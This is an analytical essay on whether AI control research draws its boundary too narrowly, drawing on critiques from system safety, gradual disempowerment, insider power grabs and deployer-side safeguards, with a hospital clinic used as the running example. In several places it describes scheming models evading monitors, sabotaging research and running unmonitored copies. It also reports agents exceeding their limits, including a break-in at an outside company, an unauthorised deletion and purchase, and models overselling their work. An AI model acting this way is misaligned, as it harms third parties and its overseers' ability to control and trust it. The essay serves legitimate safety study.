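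An evaluation can include reviewers and still model them badly. Carlucci and colleagues name automation bias as a risk in code review, and Selbst and colleagues describe the same tendency to defer to a machine in judges. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model makes 100 harmful attempts and the monitor flags 90 of them. If evaluators assume that reviewers stop everything the monitor flags, they will report that 10 attempts succeed. If the reviewers are busy and approve a third of the flagged actions, 40 succeed, even though the monitor performs as it did in the test.

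The frame includes reviewers because they are part of the safeguard, but it still leaves out the people the AI affects. Selbst and colleagues also want designers to consider what people who "live alongside" a technology will do. Here, those people would include patients, customers and the staff of outside organisations. A claim about stolen weights may not have to take them into account, but a claim about safety for the public does.

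Research labeled "sociotechnical" doesn't necessarily include these people either. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) surveys research with that label and identifies 32 papers that define alignment as a set of safety constraints. The social part of these papers is typically a set of standards for what a model should refuse to do. Researchers often take these standards from existing datasets without checking whether they suit a different population or use.

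### Dobbe's argument from system safety

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology objects to the boundary on engineering grounds. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, a review of risks by 96 experts published in January 2025. Dobbe draws on system safety, a discipline that studies how hazards arise from the interaction of machines, people and organisations. In this discipline, safety is a property of a whole system in its environment, including operators, users and working procedures as well as software.

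Dobbe argues that AI safety researchers confuse safety with reliability, which a single component can have. A highly accurate facial recognition system may work perfectly for someone using it to persecute a minority. An unreliable component can also be part of a safe system. Weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but pilots can update them with live measurements and are trained for sudden changes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) similarly notes that every component of an AI system can work properly and a loss may still follow because of conditions in the environment.

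He also criticises the International AI Safety Report's definition of a system as one or more AI models combined with components such as user interfaces and content filters. Because this definition leaves out the user, he argues, it also excludes measures that act on people and organisations, such as protocols, training requirements and bans. A narrow boundary therefore affects which solutions people consider as well as which harms they count.

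The point about reliability has little force against control, which already evaluates a system rather than a component by testing whether the safeguards hold when the model can't be trusted. The point about excluded measures is more damaging. If an evaluation covers only the developer, nobody involved will ask whether a hospital should have used a simpler tool. Dobbe thinks simpler models, or other solutions altogether, may be the more logical choice in many safety-critical settings.

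The best reply comes from Carlucci and colleagues, who use the methods of system safety themselves. They applied three of them to AI coding agents inside a typical developer and drew the system boundary at the edge of the company. They concede that this "appears to understate the stakes", because society could suffer far worse losses than the company. But they argue that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on.

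Their results suggest that an analysis with this boundary can still find problems in how people and organisations work. The published safety frameworks described monitoring and access controls in some detail but often did not specify who was responsible for important decisions. For example, one named authority could temporarily expand a deployment before an audit, but the documents named nobody with the corresponding power to restrict one. Carlucci and colleagues note that these are gaps in the public record, and companies may have filled them internally.

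Dobbe also accepts that safety work needs boundaries. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which he wrote with two colleagues, gives the example of a construction company repairing a roof. The company can put up fences on that roof but not on the neighbour's. However, the example limits where the company can act, not whose injuries it should count. If a loose tile could hit a passer-by, the company should still do something about it.

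The method doesn't determine whose injuries count. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), an analyst begins by identifying the outcomes stakeholders want to avoid, so the result depends on who the stakeholders are. Carlucci and colleagues start from what the developer's stakeholders would find unacceptable and concentrate on the loss of proprietary information and of human control over the company's infrastructure and code. A hospital's patients would list different losses. System safety therefore supports Dobbe's demand to include people and organisations in the analysis, but it doesn't show that the boundary has to extend beyond the developer.

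### Lazar, Nelson and the meaning of "safety"

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made a broader criticism in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in July 2023. They say in the opening summary, which appears in the Social Science Research Council's notice of the article, that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety cannot answer critical questions. They argue that only a sociotechnical approach can limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI. They also note that major companies were reportedly investing in AI safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems.

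According to Stanford's Center for Ethics in Society, Lazar thinks the best hope is to combine technical work with an equally strong understanding of incentives and power. Some technical researchers working on AI risk hold similar views. Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, argues that no area of technical research, including technical alignment, is certain to help humanity regardless of how people apply it. Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025), who include several AI safety researchers, build on work by Lazar and Nelson and by Selbst and colleagues in their *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*.

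The main reply is that different problems need different names and different specialists. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. He wants separate names for preventing AI from killing everyone and for making banks' automated loan decisions fair. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks, advises people to be more precise about their concerns. Albergotti compares a single field for every AI harm to a workplace safety agency that also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions.

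Nelson answered that work on safe algorithms had always used a broad definition and that others were now trying to narrow it. But the history of the word doesn't determine which problems control researchers should work on. Yudkowsky and Aguirre give good reasons not to combine everything into one field. Their advice also implies that a developer that has tested only for escape and sabotage should say so instead of calling its AI "safe". Selbst and colleagues ask something similar of fairness researchers.

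Lazar and Nelson make a stronger claim that using separate names does not address: even the extreme dangers of advanced AI require a sociotechnical approach. The break-in at Hugging Face gives this claim some support. *AI as Normal Technology* says known control methods would have prevented it. If so, OpenAI's decisions about which safeguards to use were at least partly at fault. Studying those decisions requires a model of the company, though not necessarily of the public.

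### Whose interests the framing serves

Critics also say the framing protects AI companies. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that the narrow technical focus of value alignment, together with talk of misaligned AI as a threat to human survival, helps those who develop and deploy AI evade accountability. They cite earlier work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres for this claim. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute warns that AI risk management, on its current course, will suit the working methods and technical experts of large companies but won't reduce harm enough. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a related effect, in which a discipline's boundaries influence whom people regard as experts and include in political discussions.

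Smart and colleagues offer evidence that alignment research neglects the question of whose values matter. They read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 91% did not say which groups' values an AI should follow. The papers date from 2016 to 2024, so the review misses recent work. The readers also disagreed on many classifications. Two readers agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, and only 51% of the time on whether it treated values as fixed or changing. More importantly, the review covered value alignment rather than control, and it did not test whether the framing helps companies evade accountability.

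Control may make it harder for a company to avoid blame. A developer that has adopted control can't excuse a disaster by saying that its model was unexpectedly misaligned, because the developer should have had safeguards for that possibility. And even if a framing suits powerful companies, the threats it describes may still be real.

This answer covers only the outcomes that a control evaluation counts as failures, and a developer that runs its own evaluation normally chooses those outcomes. The developer could prevent all of them while its customers suffer harms that nobody inside the company tested for. Publishing the list of outcomes, along with the harms it leaves out, would at least let outsiders challenge the choice.

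## The case that the line misses other routes to catastrophe

Some critics of control agree that catastrophe is what matters, but think a scheming model inside the developer is not its most likely cause, or that stopping such a model could raise the risk of other catastrophes. If they are right, the boundary is wrong even for a threat model meant to cover only catastrophes.

### Wentworth on bad research without scheming

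In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth says that control research addresses only deliberate deception, and only in the first AIs capable enough to transform research. He thinks such deception accounts for a small share of the danger.

He describes a company that has AI of roughly human ability and uses it to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The AI produces "slop", work that looks sound at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can test an alignment method on a superintelligence without building one, and the safety team has little experience with the problem, so it accepts the work. The company then builds a superintelligence it cannot align, even though no model has schemed and every safeguard has worked.

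In a variant of the story, the AI flatters the researchers with clever arguments that their favourite ideas will succeed. Wentworth expects the worst slop in research that is hard to check, because training rewards whatever evaluators approve of, and a model can learn to exploit their biases. The same AI could therefore make breakthroughs in mathematics while producing worthless alignment research.

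Wentworth's argument depends on how likely faulty research is to cause a catastrophe. Let *s* be the chance that early AI schemes successfully and causes a catastrophe, and *w* the chance that faulty research causes one if scheming doesn't. The chance of avoiding both is (1 − *s*)(1 − *w*), and perfect control could raise it by at most *s*(1 − *w*). Wentworth considers 2–20% a sensible range for successful early scheming. If *s* is 10% and *w* is 60%, the chance of avoiding both is 36%. Perfect control would raise it to 40%, but reducing *w* to 50% would raise it to 45%. If *w* is instead 5%, perfect control adds 9.5 percentage points and perfect research adds 4.5. Wentworth clearly thinks *w* is high, but he has no measurement of it.

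The calculation also treats scheming and slop as separate dangers, although a scheming model could write bad research on purpose. When a reader suggested that scheming would make slop much harder to deal with, Wentworth replied that AIs at that stage probably wouldn't scheme enough, or competently enough, for scheming to be the main issue.

Shlegeris called the critique a reasonable account of control's limitations, but not a convincing reason to give control less than about 20% of all safety research effort. To him, preventing early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research seemed robustly useful. He counts getting good research out of a scheming AI as part of control, and said researchers had mostly studied concentrated failures because these were technically simpler. He considers getting good research out of an AI that isn't scheming a valuable but different problem.

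Greenblatt disputed how much the early AIs would have to discover. The trusted successors in his plan would not need to be superintelligent, and he doubted that making them trustworthy requires whole new research agendas.

About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that Shlegeris had not really argued against the core of the critique, and conceded that he himself had not argued strongly against Shlegeris's position. They disagreed about how likely early scheming is and how hard it is to fix compared with other problems, but they had not debated those questions.

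Shlegeris's own definition of control excludes the danger that most concerns Wentworth. A developer could therefore pass every control evaluation and still cause the catastrophe Wentworth describes, however likely that catastrophe is. Wentworth's view that most of the danger lies outside control is a judgement, which Greenblatt's 2026 account of models that oversold their work modestly supports. That view would be weaker if independent teams checked AI-written safety research thoroughly and found it as reliable as AI work in fields where checking is easy, or if investigators kept finding competent schemers in ordinary use.

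### Kulveit on lost warnings

Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, argues in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* that control could do harm by succeeding. He notes that society already has many defences against a takeover by a single agent, and that it is not easy, for example, to overthrow the Chinese government. He thinks that in most cases where control would stop a misaligned AI, these defences would have stopped it anyway, and the public would have received a medium-sized warning. If the AI company stops it first, he expects outsiders to hear only a vague statement that the company's safety systems worked.

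A later post, *The Control Paradox*, goes further, claiming that releasing a dangerous misaligned model to the public is much better than keeping it under control inside a company, where it drives research. It concedes that this depends on the "somewhat dubious" assumption that an alarmed public would improve matters.

Greenblatt took Kulveit's concern seriously but doubted that control does more harm than good. Companies that look for misbehaviour will usually find more evidence of it. Kulveit's argument depends on incidents that control would prevent, that would provoke a strong public response, and that carry little existential risk. Greenblatt thought there were few of these. A capable AI would probably avoid doing obvious damage until it had a good chance of winning. Sabotaged research and unmonitored copies in the data centre would cause no public incident, so nobody outside the company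 would catch them.

Kulveit replied that it matters who sees the evidence, since a company that catches its own model may not take strong action. He pointed to "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that alarmed people in early 2023. Proper control would have kept it from the public. He also mentioned aviation, where fatal accidents forced governments to act on problems that experts already knew about. He expects AI incidents of every size, and fears that control will prevent the small and medium ones but not the largest. Greenblatt answered that Sydney had done little to motivate a response, and that he did not expect serious public accidents until it was too late.

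The Hugging Face break-in supports each of them on one point. It harmed an outside company and became public well short of a takeover, so medium-sized incidents do happen. But OpenAI learned of its agents' activity from the victim, and better monitoring would have given the company evidence earlier. The break-in can't show how much OpenAI would have disclosed if it had stopped the agents itself.

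Kulveit's argument depends on that, so it concerns disclosure as much as control. Requiring companies to report blocked attempts in detail could preserve both the safeguard and the warning. If companies published the reports and governments acted on them, Kulveit's fear would be largely unfounded. The fear would also be weaker if public incidents led to no lasting change, because control would then be removing warnings that nobody heeds.

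Kulveit also suggested that the line of defence between AI companies and the rest of the world may matter more than the one between a company and its models, because he expects AIs to gain a lot of influence inside these companies by default. They could do so through long conversations with staff about alignment, for example. Greenblatt saw no reason why control couldn't cover such conversations, but Kulveit doubted that anyone could easily measure whether an AI was leading people astray.

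### How people could lose influence without a rogue model

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that requires no scheming and no sudden jump in capability. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. If AI replaces that work and thought, institutions lose a reason to serve people, who no longer have the means to make them do so.

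People can buy what they want because others pay for their work. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. A company that insists on human decisions will be slower and more expensive than rivals that use AI, which they can copy for the price of computing power. Workers and employers will also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely. As wages fall, consumers have less influence over what companies produce, and strikes put less pressure on employers.

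People might still become richer through investments or government payments while losing control of the economy's direction. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the absolute version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities.

Culture also depends on people, because ideas and customs have needed human minds to spread. A custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage it could do. If AIs write, select and pass on most ideas, a destructive one can survive without healthy human followers. The Sydney chatbot persona is an early and mostly harmless example of an idea spreading between AIs. News stories and posts about it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring it out even in models from other companies. People also have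 good reasons to let AI into their lives, since it can offer more patience and affection than most of them can get from others. But societies need time to learn a new technology's risks, and AI could change culture faster than they can adapt.

States have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which encouraged governments to educate them and give them political rights. Governments funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, and a government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. AI police and soldiers would remove another check on power, because human ones can refuse orders. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, they might become too complicated for citizens to challenge. Elections could continue but have little effect on what the government did.

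A remedy in one area can make problems in another worse. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they depend on the state more than it depends on them. Companies can also spend their AI profits on lobbying and advertising to weaken the rules that protect workers.

A control monitor might also find nothing to flag during a gradual loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this risk as unintentional and caused by many agents. It concludes that much of the work to manage it belongs downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met.

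Kulveit and colleagues' theory leaves out much of what people might do to resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects political movements and conflict to change the course of events, perhaps before advanced AI arrives. Kulveit and colleagues do argue that resistance could fail, chiefly because those who resist will lose to competitors who don't, but they offer no test of this prediction about politics. Jedlička's alternative isn't necessarily reassuring, since he expects major disruption.

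Gradual disempowerment could be catastrophic without involving anything a developer could call a breach. The parallel with oil states makes one step in the argument plausible, but the claims that AI will replace people in almost every role and that the resulting losses of influence will add up to permanent disempowerment are forecasts. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking human influence through measures such as labour's share of national income, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the share of popular content that people create.

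These measures may not give much warning. In one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only as automation nears completion. Steady wages today would therefore be weak evidence against the theory. Stronger evidence would be an economy in which AI did most of the work and people still had real influence over companies and governments.

### Critch and Russell on harms with no one responsible

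The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell sort large-scale risks by accountability in *TASRA* (2023). They ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those responsible acted together, and whether they acted deliberately. They argue that most earlier work on these risks focused on a single misaligned system, which is only one source of danger.

The table lists their six types and applies them to a control evaluation like those described earlier, in which the model is the adversary.

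| Source of the harm | Example in Critch and Russell | Would the evaluation cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| No one in particular is responsible | Automated companies trade with one another until they no longer need people | No |
| The technology has a bigger effect than its creators expected | An advice chatbot leads whole groups of friends to quit jobs or college | Only if the model is scheming |
| The technology has a worse effect than its creators expected | An email assistant learns to make users anxious, because they then accept more of its suggestions | Only if the model is scheming |
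| The creators don't care about the harm | A company keeps a profitable system despite staff concerns about its effect on users | No |
| Criminals use the technology as a weapon | Someone adapts a delivery drone to carry explosives | No |
| States use the technology as a weapon | Governments use armed drones for mass killing | No |

Their story for the first type, "the production web", begins with software that helps managers make decisions. Companies that automate more can operate faster and more cheaply, and they prefer to trade with others that can keep up. Eventually a group of automated companies can supply one another with materials, buildings and machines without human labour. Life improves for most people at first. The companies pursue profit and market share, as they learned from human managers, but they no longer need people to achieve either. By the time people agree that the companies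 are doing harm, they rely on those companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down safely.

The production web story is fiction, and the main real case in *TASRA* is much milder. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. This is good evidence that separate systems can cause harm together when no single company is responsible. However, people intervened and reversed the damage, so the crash doesn't show that an automated economy would escape correction. If regulators continued to stop and correct such failures as markets became more automated, the production web would look less likely.

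A developer can't find this kind of failure by testing its own model, because the failure comes from dealings between companies. Critch and Russell want one or more institutions to watch those dealings worldwide and assess whether people can still shut the systems down.

### Großmann on groups of aligned systems

Großmann's argument about groups of aligned systems is more general. He writes that alignment "does not compose", so somebody has to establish it again at each level. In one of his examples, software decides where to send police. Officers record more crime where they patrol more, the software learns from those records, and it sends still more officers to the same places. This can happen even if the records are accurate wherever the police go. In another example, a hacking group asks an aligned AI for help with an unfamiliar computer system. The AI explains the system's design, interprets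 its logs and adapts some code. Each answer is permissible, but together they make the attack possible.

Some experiments provide evidence for this. In one that Großmann cites, pressure to conform moved a population of agents to the opposite of the position each would have taken by default. In another, changing the order in which agents interacted substantially altered their collective decisions.

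One sound counterexample refutes the claim that a system made of aligned parts is always safe. But Großmann's examples don't show how often groups go wrong or how severe the results would be. Unfair policing is a serious harm, but not the kind of catastrophe control is meant to prevent. The gap in control is widest where agents from different companies interact, because one developer's evaluation doesn't cover another developer's agents. Großmann's concern would matter less in practice if large groups of agents from different companies reliably behaved as well as single agents, including when dealing with real institutions.

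### When the developer's leaders are the danger

In all these arguments, the developer fails to prevent a harm. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) considers a case in which the developer's leaders cause the harm. The report, written for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming in AI, concerns the most advanced models, which companies use internally before anyone outside sees them.

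The company in their scenario uses its best AI to speed up AI research. In a rough calculation, they suppose that efficiency gains, which would normally cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, now cut it to a ninth. The company therefore makes two normal years' progress in one. The improvement comes from software, so outsiders see no new data centres or chip purchases. An executive and a few trusted researchers then have unrestricted access to an AI far more capable than any on the market.

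A small group could use AI to manipulate voters, hack automated military systems or develop weapons in secret. A coup normally needs many accomplices, any of whom might refuse or expose the plan, but with enough capable AI the group might not need them. Stix and colleagues also describe a version without a plot, in which governments come to depend on a company's AI for advice and strategic operations, and power passes to whoever controls it.

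Control designed only for hostile models could make such a group stronger, because its members could rely on models they would otherwise have reason to distrust. Even with every safeguard working, a model could still openly refuse to help. But if it pretended to help while sabotaging the plot, that is the kind of behaviour the monitors are designed to stop.

Some control research considers the risk of people seizing power, and Redwood expects some of its safeguards to help against that too. But they would work only if the leaders could not switch them off or grant themselves exceptions. DeepMind's roadmap, which assumes that all employees are trustworthy, would not test whether leaders could do so. Stix and colleagues recommend strict rules on who may use internal models and for what, as well as reports to selected government agencies.

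In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the problem goes beyond company leaders. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people, including easier access to dangerous technologies, rather than the possibility of it going rogue. He also warns that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Critics have made the same objection to control, because it could help companies use untrusted AI for capability research as well as safety research. Shlegeris replied that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, but added that this does not make it wrong.

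Stix and colleagues present their scenario as hypothetical and acknowledge that the public knows little about how companies use AI internally. The scenario still shows that protecting a developer from its model is different from protecting the public from the developer. It is much less certain whether one company could secretly gain a decisive lead. The danger would be smaller if rival companies stayed close in capability, since none could easily overpower the others. It would also be smaller if independent auditors with access to the company's records found that even its most senior executives could not run a model without monitoring.

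## The case for extending control to deployers, users and bystanders

A milder criticism of the boundary is that control's method is sound but protects too few parties. Developers already ask what their own models could do if they were hostile. A hospital or a power company could ask the same about a model it buys, and test its safeguards to protect patients or customers.

A clinic might use an AI agent to read patients' messages, update their records, book appointments and draft referral letters. The clinic is the deployer, its staff are the users, and most of its patients are third parties. A hostile agent could leak or corrupt thousands of records, even though the clinic doesn't hold the model's weights and so can't lose them.

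### Grace Kind's four subtypes

Grace Kind takes her definition of control from Redwood. *A Three-Facet Framework for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a user who asks an agent to trade shares, but the agent tries to steal from the user's bank account instead. In a companion post, *Subtypes of Control in AI Alignment* (2025), Kind divides control into four subtypes by who is harmed and whether the user wanted the harm. By "user" she means whoever deploys the AI, which is the clinic in the table's examples.

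| Subtype | Who suffers the harm | Did the user direct it? | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The user | No | The agent steals from the clinic's bank account |
| B | Other people | No | The agent sends patients' records to a stranger |
| C | The user | Yes | The owner has the agent wipe the clinic's accounts |
| D | Other people | Yes | The owner has the agent add false diagnoses to patients' records, to bill for more treatment |

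If safeguards are costly, Kind expects deployers to pay mainly for those of subtype A, which protect the deployers themselves. Subtype B can become subtype A if the deployer is legally liable for the harm. Safeguards of subtypes C and D work against the deployer's wishes, so she expects them to come from someone other than the deployer. She thinks subtype D probably matters most while AI is close to human ability, and subtype B once AI is far beyond human ability.

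Kind offers no data on what deployers pay for, but other industries provide some evidence. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo, the most cautious, did best commercially, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The harms fell partly on other road users, but the companies still suffered commercially for them. Social media companies have faced much less pressure, which the essay attributes partly to the difficulty of tracing a social harm to a product. Four companies are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that a deployer will pay to protect other people when those people can tell who hurt them. A patient who receives the wrong drug may be more likely to find out what went wrong than one whose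 referral letter was never sent.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, offer a method that deployers could use. Their report, also for Apollo Research, is about loss of control, meaning roughly that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Researchers don't agree on which abilities would let an AI cause this, or how strong those abilities would have to be. The report therefore concentrates on three things outside the model that people can change now:

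- **Deployment context** is the job the AI does, together with the place where it does it. A system that transcribes old military documents carries much less risk than one that helps to choose military targets.
- **Affordances** are the means the AI has of affecting the world, such as an email account or internet access.
- **Permissions** are the actions it is authorised to take with those means. An AI might be able to open a social media site but not be allowed to post there.

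A context is high-stakes if a malfunction would probably do severe damage and if complexity and lack of time make the failure likely to spread. Stix and colleagues include critical infrastructure, and cite a European Union directive that lists health, energy and drinking water among the most critical sectors. A water company could use one model both to summarise maintenance reports and to operate pumps, but only operating the pumps would put the water supply at direct risk. The company knows which other systems rely on the pumps, so it can work out how a failure would spread better than the model's developer can. Stix and colleagues say people should reject a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

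They work through the example of an agent that manages somebody's email. They would remove its internet access, which it doesn't need to answer messages, and let it archive messages but not delete them. Because it might attach a confidential file to an email, they would either limit it to one folder or require the user's approval before it sends anything. They would also let it see when the user is busy but not why.

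The clinic could adapt all of this. Its agent might open only the records of patients who have written in or have an appointment that day, propose prescription changes without making them, and send letters only to addresses the clinic has approved.

Unlike Redwood's ranking, the framework covers malfunctions that don't arise from misalignment. But Stix and colleagues set its severity threshold at the level of damage the US government uses to identify national-level events. They set aside "deviations", which do limited harm and are easy to contain. Their examples are an AI that deleted a database after being told not to change the code, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. The corruption of one clinic's records would fall far below the threshold, even though the same precautions would help prevent it.

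### Defences downstream of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse belong downstream, where people try to use a model's output to cause harm. They reason that whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. For example, an attacker might use AI to read public profiles and then write a persuasive email to a company's employee. Each task is innocent by itself, and the model doesn't have the context to distinguish marketing from fraud. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the fraud without anyone having to judge the request made to the model.

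A developer could give the model more information about its users so that it could judge their intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would breach the principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the access its task requires. It would also create another store of personal data for attackers to steal. If the clinic's agent could read every staff file to decide whom to trust, it would be a new danger to the staff.

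They extend the argument to misaligned AI, since better-defended infrastructure is harder to attack whoever the attacker is. They prefer to place control at the lowest possible level, with deployers and users before developers and governments. The techniques they list as useful include automatic shutdown when a system crosses a safety limit, reversible actions, and simpler AI systems that oversee more capable but less reliable ones. The last is essentially Redwood's trusted monitor, so a clinic that followed their advice could end up using tools from AI control.

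Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Redwood about how much a deployer can learn from experience. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, partly because organisations require a system to perform reliably on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A scheming model might behave well on the minor tasks in order to be trusted with the important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also call deception an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it, but a deployer such as a clinic cannot inspect the internals of a model it rents.

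One of their examples also weakens the case for their confidence in deployers. A tool made by the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The failure shows why hospitals should test a tool in their own wards, but also that they may adopt it before anyone has properly tested it there.

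### A hostile agent and a patient as the victim

Suppose first that the clinic's agent is misaligned and has the goal of harming patients. The clinic can run an ordinary control evaluation in which the forbidden outcomes include changing a medication list without a clinician's approval or sending a record to an unapproved address. Like an evaluation in the developer's data centre, it assumes the agent is hostile and uses a monitor and a red team.

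The test would also protect somewhat against honest mistakes. A hostile agent can take any action a confused one might take, so if the red team truly cannot get a wrong dose into a record, neither can a confused agent with the same access. But red teams miss things, and a monitor trained to spot malice might overlook an ordinary error. Shah and colleagues suggest guarding against mistakes more directly, with a "shield" that verifies whether an action is safe before the AI takes it. A shield at the clinic could check every proposed dose against the patient's weight and allergies, whatever the reason for the change.

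Timing is harder than in much of control research because a false allergy entry could hurt a patient the same afternoon, so the clinic has to hold risky changes until somebody approves them. If the agent makes 400 changes a day, the monitor flags 5% of them and each takes three minutes to review, reviewing them takes an hour of staff time a day. At 20% it takes four hours, and the staff are more likely to rubber-stamp changes, a risk Narayanan and Kapoor warn of.

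### A dishonest user

Now suppose the agent does as its users ask, and a receptionist asks for a neighbour's medical history. The request looks just like one for a patient at the desk. To tell them apart, the clinic has to judge the purpose of the request, using its appointment list, the staff rota and the receptionist's duties. The red team would have to play the staff as well as the model. Shah and colleagues treat misuse and misalignment separately because of differences like these.

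Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written mostly by Greenblatt, applies control-like methods to cases where the user is the adversary. It considers a developer that sells access to a powerful model and can't rely on the model to refuse every dangerous request. The developer checks customers' identities, has several AI monitors look for suspicious requests, sends the worst to human experts, and bans or reports offenders.

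The plan relies on the attacker needing many requests. If a monitor catches each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. In Redwood Research's example, *p* is 5% and the attacker needs 100 requests, so the chance of detection is 99.4%. Independence matters because a user who finds a reliable way past all the monitors may never be caught.

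The receptionist needs only one request, so the same monitor would have a 5% chance of catching it. The clinic would do better to limit each person's access in advance, so that the agent never shows anyone a record they couldn't open themselves. The clinic could also tell patients who has looked at their records, since a patient may recognise a name that a monitor wouldn't flag.

The receptionist's snooping harms others at a user's direction, but the clinic doesn't want it and has a reason to pay for a safeguard. Kind's prediction about incentives fits the owner who adds false diagnoses much better. An internal monitor would send its warnings to the owner, who is committing the fraud. Only somebody outside the clinic, such as an insurer or a regulator, would be likely to act on them.

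### No adversary at all

Finally, suppose the agent and the staff are all honest, but the doctors gradually stop reading full records because the agent's summaries are good. After a few years, they are worse at noticing what a summary leaves out. No single summary caused this harm, so a monitor would have no action to block, and a red team would have no attacker to play.

The clinic could still measure the problem by having doctors read a few complete records each month without the summaries and tracking how much they miss. If the doctors were getting worse, it could change their training or make them read certain records in full. These precautions are sensible, but they test the doctors rather than the agent, and they don't depend on treating the model as hostile.

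Stix and colleagues face a similar difficulty. They classify Critch and Russell's email assistant, which slowly makes its users anxious, as a loss of control scenario. They assume it raises the share of American adults with an anxiety disorder by one percentage point, or 2.74 million people, and estimate the extra medical costs at $6.32 billion a year. The harm therefore passes their severity threshold. But restricting the assistant's permissions would do little to prevent the harm, because the assistant causes it by suggesting wording, which is what people installed it to do.

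### Cost, focus and what a developer can see

Cost is the most obvious objection to extending control, since few clinics could pay for a red team. A company that sells the same agent to hundreds of clinics could test a standard version once and spread the cost among them, though the sepsis tool suggests that each clinic would still need some checks of its own. Some restrictions, such as archiving records instead of deleting them, cost almost nothing. Others make the agent less useful to patients. An agent that can't open old records, for example, can't notice that a new symptom matches one from ten years ago. Stix and colleagues accept that their restrictions make AI less useful, and expect competition to push deployers to loosen them.

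A second worry is that control researchers would lose their focus. Redwood Research's misuse essay says that developers should manage catastrophic misuse and that this work transfers well to control. But it also says that the solutions to the two problems will probably be mostly separate, and that most research on misuse is less valuable than work to prevent an AI takeover. This is a good reason for control researchers not to take on every problem at the clinic. The reason is weaker when only the victim changes, because hospitals and software companies could apply existing methods. Control researchers would need to publish those methods in a usable form, which takes much less effort than solving misuse.

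Developers can also object that they can't see into their customers' systems. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a developer cannot know every setting in which people will use a general-purpose model, and say it could not comply with rules requiring it to manage the risks of each one. This is a reason to give deployers the task, but not to leave patients out of the threat model.

However, a deployer can also miss harms. If one in every 10,000 of the agent's changes is harmful, a clinic with 400 changes a day would see one about every 25 days and might blame a tired nurse. Across 1,000 such clinics there would be 40 a day, enough for somebody with all the reports to find the pattern. The developer could collect those reports without reading patients' records, which would limit the loss of privacy. In return, it could tell clinics how its model had misbehaved in its own tests, so that they knew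 what to look for.

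## Who was harmed when AI agents broke their limits in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested attacked organisations that had no part in the tests. In November, Reuters reported that a popular consumer agent could read its users' private messages without their knowledge. Until then, most arguments about the boundary of AI control had relied on hypothetical cases. These real cases show who was harmed, where the problem began and who could have stopped it.

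### Hugging Face

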